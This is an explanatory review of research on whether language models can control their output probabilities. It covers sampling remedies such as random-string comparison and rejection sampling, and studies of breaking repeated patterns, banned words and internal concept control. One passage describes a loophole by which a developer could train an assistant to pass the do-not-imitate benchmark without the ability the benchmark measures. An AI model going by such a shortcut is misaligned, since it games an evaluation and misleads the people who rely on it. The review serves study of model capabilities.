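With four characters instead of 16, the binary digits 1011 would give 11, and 11/16 is about 0.69. For a 70/30 choice, any fraction below 0.7 would mean "river".

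If a model overuses the character "#", it should do so in both strings, so neither string will tend to have the higher code. The only remaining bias at each position comes from ties, which always count as 0. This argument assumes the two strings are independent, which they may not be if the first is in the model's context when it writes the second.

The researchers tested five models on five continuous distributions, such as the bell curve. By their main measure, comparing two strings was more accurate than direct requests and single strings in 24 of the 25 combinations. The test slightly favours the two-string method, because Misaki and Akiba designed the single-string method mainly for choices among named options, and it worked best for them with strings longer than the 16 characters allowed here.

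Guo and colleagues also replaced the models' strings with strings from a random number generator and had a program do the arithmetic. The error fell in every case they tested. For Claude Opus 4.6 on uniform random numbers, the largest gap between the observed and ideal cumulative distributions was 0.34 with its original strings, 0.14 after shuffling and 0.055 with the generator's strings. Much of the error that remained after shuffling therefore came from the strings. MiniMax-M2.5 got the full character comparison right in less than a quarter of its attempts, but most of its mistakes didn't push the results in any particular direction, so arithmetic mattered less than one might expect.

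The method needs many extra tokens for each answer. The researchers also warn against using it for passwords, security tokens or decisions with direct financial stakes, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

Another remedy is to give the model a proposed answer and ask only whether to keep it. Xiao and colleagues adapted this from rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. For a 70/30 choice between "river" and "candle", a program first proposes one of the two words with equal probability. The model should always accept "river" and accept "candle" three times in seven. If it rejects the word, the program proposes another. Out of every 14 proposals, the model would on average accept seven "river" and three "candle", giving the intended 70/30 ratio.

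The model still has to make a random decision, but its errors affect the final result less. If it accepts "candle" 33% of the time instead of 43%, the final share of "river" is 75%, so a ten-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a five-point error in the final share. This only helps up to a point, because a model that never accepts "candle" would still say "river" every time.

The method cut Llama's average miss across four wordings and 101 probabilities from about 20 percentage points to 6. It also helped the other three models. In the worst case, it needs about two proposals per accepted answer.

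Part of the improvement came from Llama's frequent errors in calculating the acceptance probability. When the program always proposed the same outcome, which removed the outside randomness, the average miss was 12 points with Llama's own calculation and 18 with the correct one. When the proposals were random, the miss with the correct calculation was only 7 points. The random proposals seem to account for most of the reliable improvement, and the researchers, based on their mathematical analysis, also attribute it more to the procedure than to the wording of the prompt.

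### Code and earlier answers

A model that can run code can call a random number generator, but Gu and colleagues found that this doesn't always produce varied results. Gemini models wrote sensible code, but each call started a fresh copy of the program, apparently from the same internal state, so the results repeated. Telling the model to seed the generator with the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out this step. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results.

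In another test, models received the generator's code and a seed, and worked through the steps in writing. Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5% of the time. But when the models had to choose their own seeds, they favoured certain ones and the bias returned.

Showing a model its earlier answers also helps, because it can then pick options it has neglected. With the full history in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's random digits were reasonably even, but it tended to avoid digits it had used recently. With only the last answer visible, it mostly jumped between 7 and a low digit, 1 or 2. When it wrote a long list in one reply, the digits sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten. Similarly, West and Potts found that when post-trained models listed ten numbers from 0 to 10, they usually repeated none, whereas truly random lists most often contained three repeats.

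A history therefore fixes the totals without making each answer unpredictable. It also forces the calls to run one after another, which is slow.

### Control or calculation?

For many purposes, such as spreading the correct answers in a quiz evenly over A, B, C and D, it doesn't matter how a model gets the proportions right. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-9B put 64% of the correct answers in position C, but with two-string comparison it put between 24% and 26% in each position.

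SAD's output-control task tests a different ability, control over next-word probabilities. The grader reads those probabilities, so the model cannot write a random string or run a program first. Even if it could write a string, the calculation from that string, like other written reasoning, would usually settle the answer before the model stated it. The model would be calculating from a random input instead of controlling its next-word probabilities.

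The methods differ in how much they rely on the model's own distribution. Methods that use supplied numbers or code rely on it almost not at all. Generating a random string requires the model to spread its probability over many characters, but not in any exact proportion. Rejection sampling is closest to the original task, because the model must still accept some proposals with roughly the right probability. Xiao and colleagues say it works around the model's biased logits rather than correcting them.

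Models would probably need training to correct these misses. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research in which transformers, the type of network behind these models, learned to behave randomly through specific training, but caution that this may be difficult for current language models. They offer a more practical suggestion, a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls. The tool would leave the model's own distribution unchanged.

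## Can models avoid the continuation that comes most naturally?

In the interview republished by The Cognitive Revolution, Evans uses "0, 1" as an example of a do-not-imitate pattern. The model must write it fifty times and then switch to something like random letters, even though the natural continuation after a hundred alternating digits is another 0.

To stop at the right place, the model has to keep count, because the text looks much the same after 20 repeats as after 50. If a model didn't count and broke the pattern with a fixed probability *h* after each repeat, it would have to continue 49 times and then stop, so its chance of success would be (1 − *h*)⁴⁹ × *h*. This is at most 0.7%, when *h* is 1/50. A model that does the task well must keep the probability of a break near 0 after each of the first 49 repeats and raise it to nearly 1 after the 50th.

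The model also has to keep following an instruction that gets further away with every repeat, and to choose an ending that is unlikely. "And so on" would break the pattern, but a base model might give it a fair probability. Even a model with all these skills could fail if the probability of another 0 stayed too high.

There is little recent direct evidence on the whole task. Most of the evidence below comes from simpler tests, many of them on old or small models.

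### Short patterns and famous phrases

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One winning task asked for six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly. The prompt already contained "A, B, A, B, A", so the model only had to choose A over B for the last symbol rather than think up an ending. It hardly needed to count, and the instruction was one line above.

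Nearly all the larger models still continued the pattern every time. The exceptions, two versions of GPT-4 and a series of GPT-3 models fine-tuned on highly rated answers, also did poorly. The smallest models sometimes answered correctly, perhaps because they were worse at picking up the pattern. The word "unexpectedly" is a little vague, but the people who checked a sample of the questions all agreed with the intended answers.

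Another winning task used famous quotations, which SAD also uses. The model had to write a quote that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy". In most series of models, the larger models did worse, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

In a third task, Resisting Correction, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. One sentence had "prios" where the writer presumably meant "priors". Larger models were more likely to fix the typo. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series that developers had fine-tuned to be better assistants, so training a model to be helpful doesn't necessarily make it better at following this kind of instruction.

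These trends don't always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the contest's eleven winning tasks. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on all eleven either stayed flat or eventually recovered as models grew. However, the model can imitate the example, so success with one doesn't show that the instruction alone would have been enough.

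### Unusual sentences become ordinary ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that next-word training should affect a model's answers even when probability is irrelevant to the task. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure could solve. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet.

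The test sentences came in three sets: 100 from a news site, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and the second set with its words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The procedure for reversing a list of words is the same whether the answer is a likely sentence or an unlikely one, but GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was likely and 53% of the time when it was unlikely.

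McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model isn't sure how to decode a word, its best guess depends on how well each candidate fits the code and how likely the candidate is in ordinary text. Suppose the code favours "otters" over "others" by 20 to 1, but "others" is 1,000 times more likely in that sentence. The model should then favour "others" by 50 to 1. The researchers claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models perform it.

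To test this, they changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one, encoded the sentences and asked the models to decode them. Both models wrote the ordinary word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about collaboration, and "a bridge of their owl" became "a bridge of their own". With a shift of ten places, which is much rarer online, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of decoding the sentence, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

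The researchers relate these changes to the typo corrections in Resisting Correction, although "otters" is spelled correctly. They note that the habit is often useful, since most people want their typos fixed. They claim that unlikely answers are harder for models to produce, not that models can't produce them, and they mostly used simple prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

The same bias may affect counting. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one example but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29. A model asked for 47 repeats of "0, 1" might write closer to 50, though this is a guess.

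Reasoning before answering helps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. When forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, GPT-4 had got only 3% right, while o1-preview got 99.9% right. But on the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

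Reasoning reduced the bias but did not remove it. Today's reasoning models are much more capable than o1-preview, so these figures may not apply to them.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Banning a single word is a simpler test of the same ability. For *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) wrote 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France. He told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, not to use that word. For each prompt, he measured the word's probability without the ban, then collected 16 answers with the ban in place.

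| Word's probability without the ban | Answers that used the word anyway |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The model used the banned word more often when that word was a more natural continuation. If *P* is the word's probability without the ban, Rana's fitted curve gives the chance of a violation as 1/(1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76*P*)), which rises from about 5% at *P* = 0 to 45% at *P* = 1. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

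In most failures, the ban seemed to lower the word's probability too little. Among the most natural words, it lowered the probability by an average of 90 percentage points when it worked and 19 when it failed. Some of this gap is inevitable, since Rana counted a ban as failing when the model's top answer still contained the word. Another popular explanation is that naming a word makes the model more likely to produce it. The ban did raise the word's probability in 27% of the failures, but it also did so in 13% of the successes.

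This test is easier than do-not-imitate in one respect. A model that avoids "Paris" can pass by giving the next most natural answer, whereas SAD requires an improbable ending.

Distance from the instruction could also matter. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the word's probability. The instruction often made the word more likely, especially when the added text was about the same topic. The effect was weakest when the added text restated the existing text, and this kind of addition is probably the closest to a repeated pattern.

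It is hard to tell how much of this effect comes from the ban, because the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the mention of the word, and any recent mention can make a word more likely. Several of the nine models were also small base models, which tend to follow instructions poorly. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, showed little or none of the effect. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a current assistant would lose track of its instruction after fifty repeats of "0, 1".

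### Refusals that developers train

Evans's comparison with copyrighted text suggests that models can avoid a very natural continuation, which he describes as a kind of self-control. With copyrighted text, however, they may have had many training examples to learn from.

Training on those examples changes the model's output distribution. Before training, the most likely text after a passage from a novel is the rest of the novel, but afterwards it may be a polite refusal, so a model that refuses is following its new default. An unfamiliar instruction doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the prompt alone has to shift the probabilities.

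This creates a loophole in the do-not-imitate task, which uses a base model to check whether the ending is unlikely. A developer could train an assistant to end every long pattern with the same strange string. The string would then be natural for the assistant but still improbable under the base model, so the assistant would pass without being able to follow a new instruction of this kind. A fair test would need patterns and kinds of ending that the training hadn't covered.

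However, the distinction between a trained habit and a new instruction isn't always clear. Post-training includes many different instructions, and a model could learn from them how to follow one it has never seen. The few successes of GPT-4 and the fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the A/B pattern are consistent with this, although the typo results are evidence against it.

### Thinking about a word without writing it

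*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looks for a similar kind of control inside the model. Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the models' activations, the numbers they compute between input and output, matched a pattern that represents the word.

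The match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Both prompts contained the word, so mentioning it can't explain the difference, but could explain why the match stayed above its normal level even when the model was told not to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to asking directly. The basic results held for every model tested, including much weaker ones, so this kind of control doesn't seem to require an especially capable model.

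In this experiment, the models could write the same sentence while their activations changed. Models can also avoid mentioning a concept while it remains detectable in their activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told small open models to avoid a concept and kept only the responses that didn't mention it. Simple classifiers could still detect the concept in the activations, and the signal was stronger than with unrelated prompts. This is partly expected when the instruction names the concept, but the signal also rose when the instruction only described it.

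A concept that a model avoids mentioning can also affect the text. In the researchers' example, a model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives might still write about cutting boards and chopping.

Internal control and output control can differ because a model processes text in layers, and only the last layer's result becomes logits. A word can be prominent in the middle layers and still end up with a tiny probability. Rana's experiments show that the decisive step can come very late. At the point where the model was about to answer, he replaced its internal state, one layer at a time, with the state from a run without the ban. Doing this in any of the first 18 of the 28 layers changed the word's probability by less than one percentage point, but doing it in the last layer raised the probability by 38 points in cases where the ban had originally worked.

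A model that can think less about "aquariums" on request may therefore still be unable to stop itself from writing another 0. A model that does break the pattern doesn't need to clear the next 0 from its activations, and it may even need to represent that 0 to avoid writing it. Written reasoning, unlike activations, consists of tokens that the model produces, yet *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that reasoning models follow instructions about the wording of their reasoning less often than instructions about their answers.
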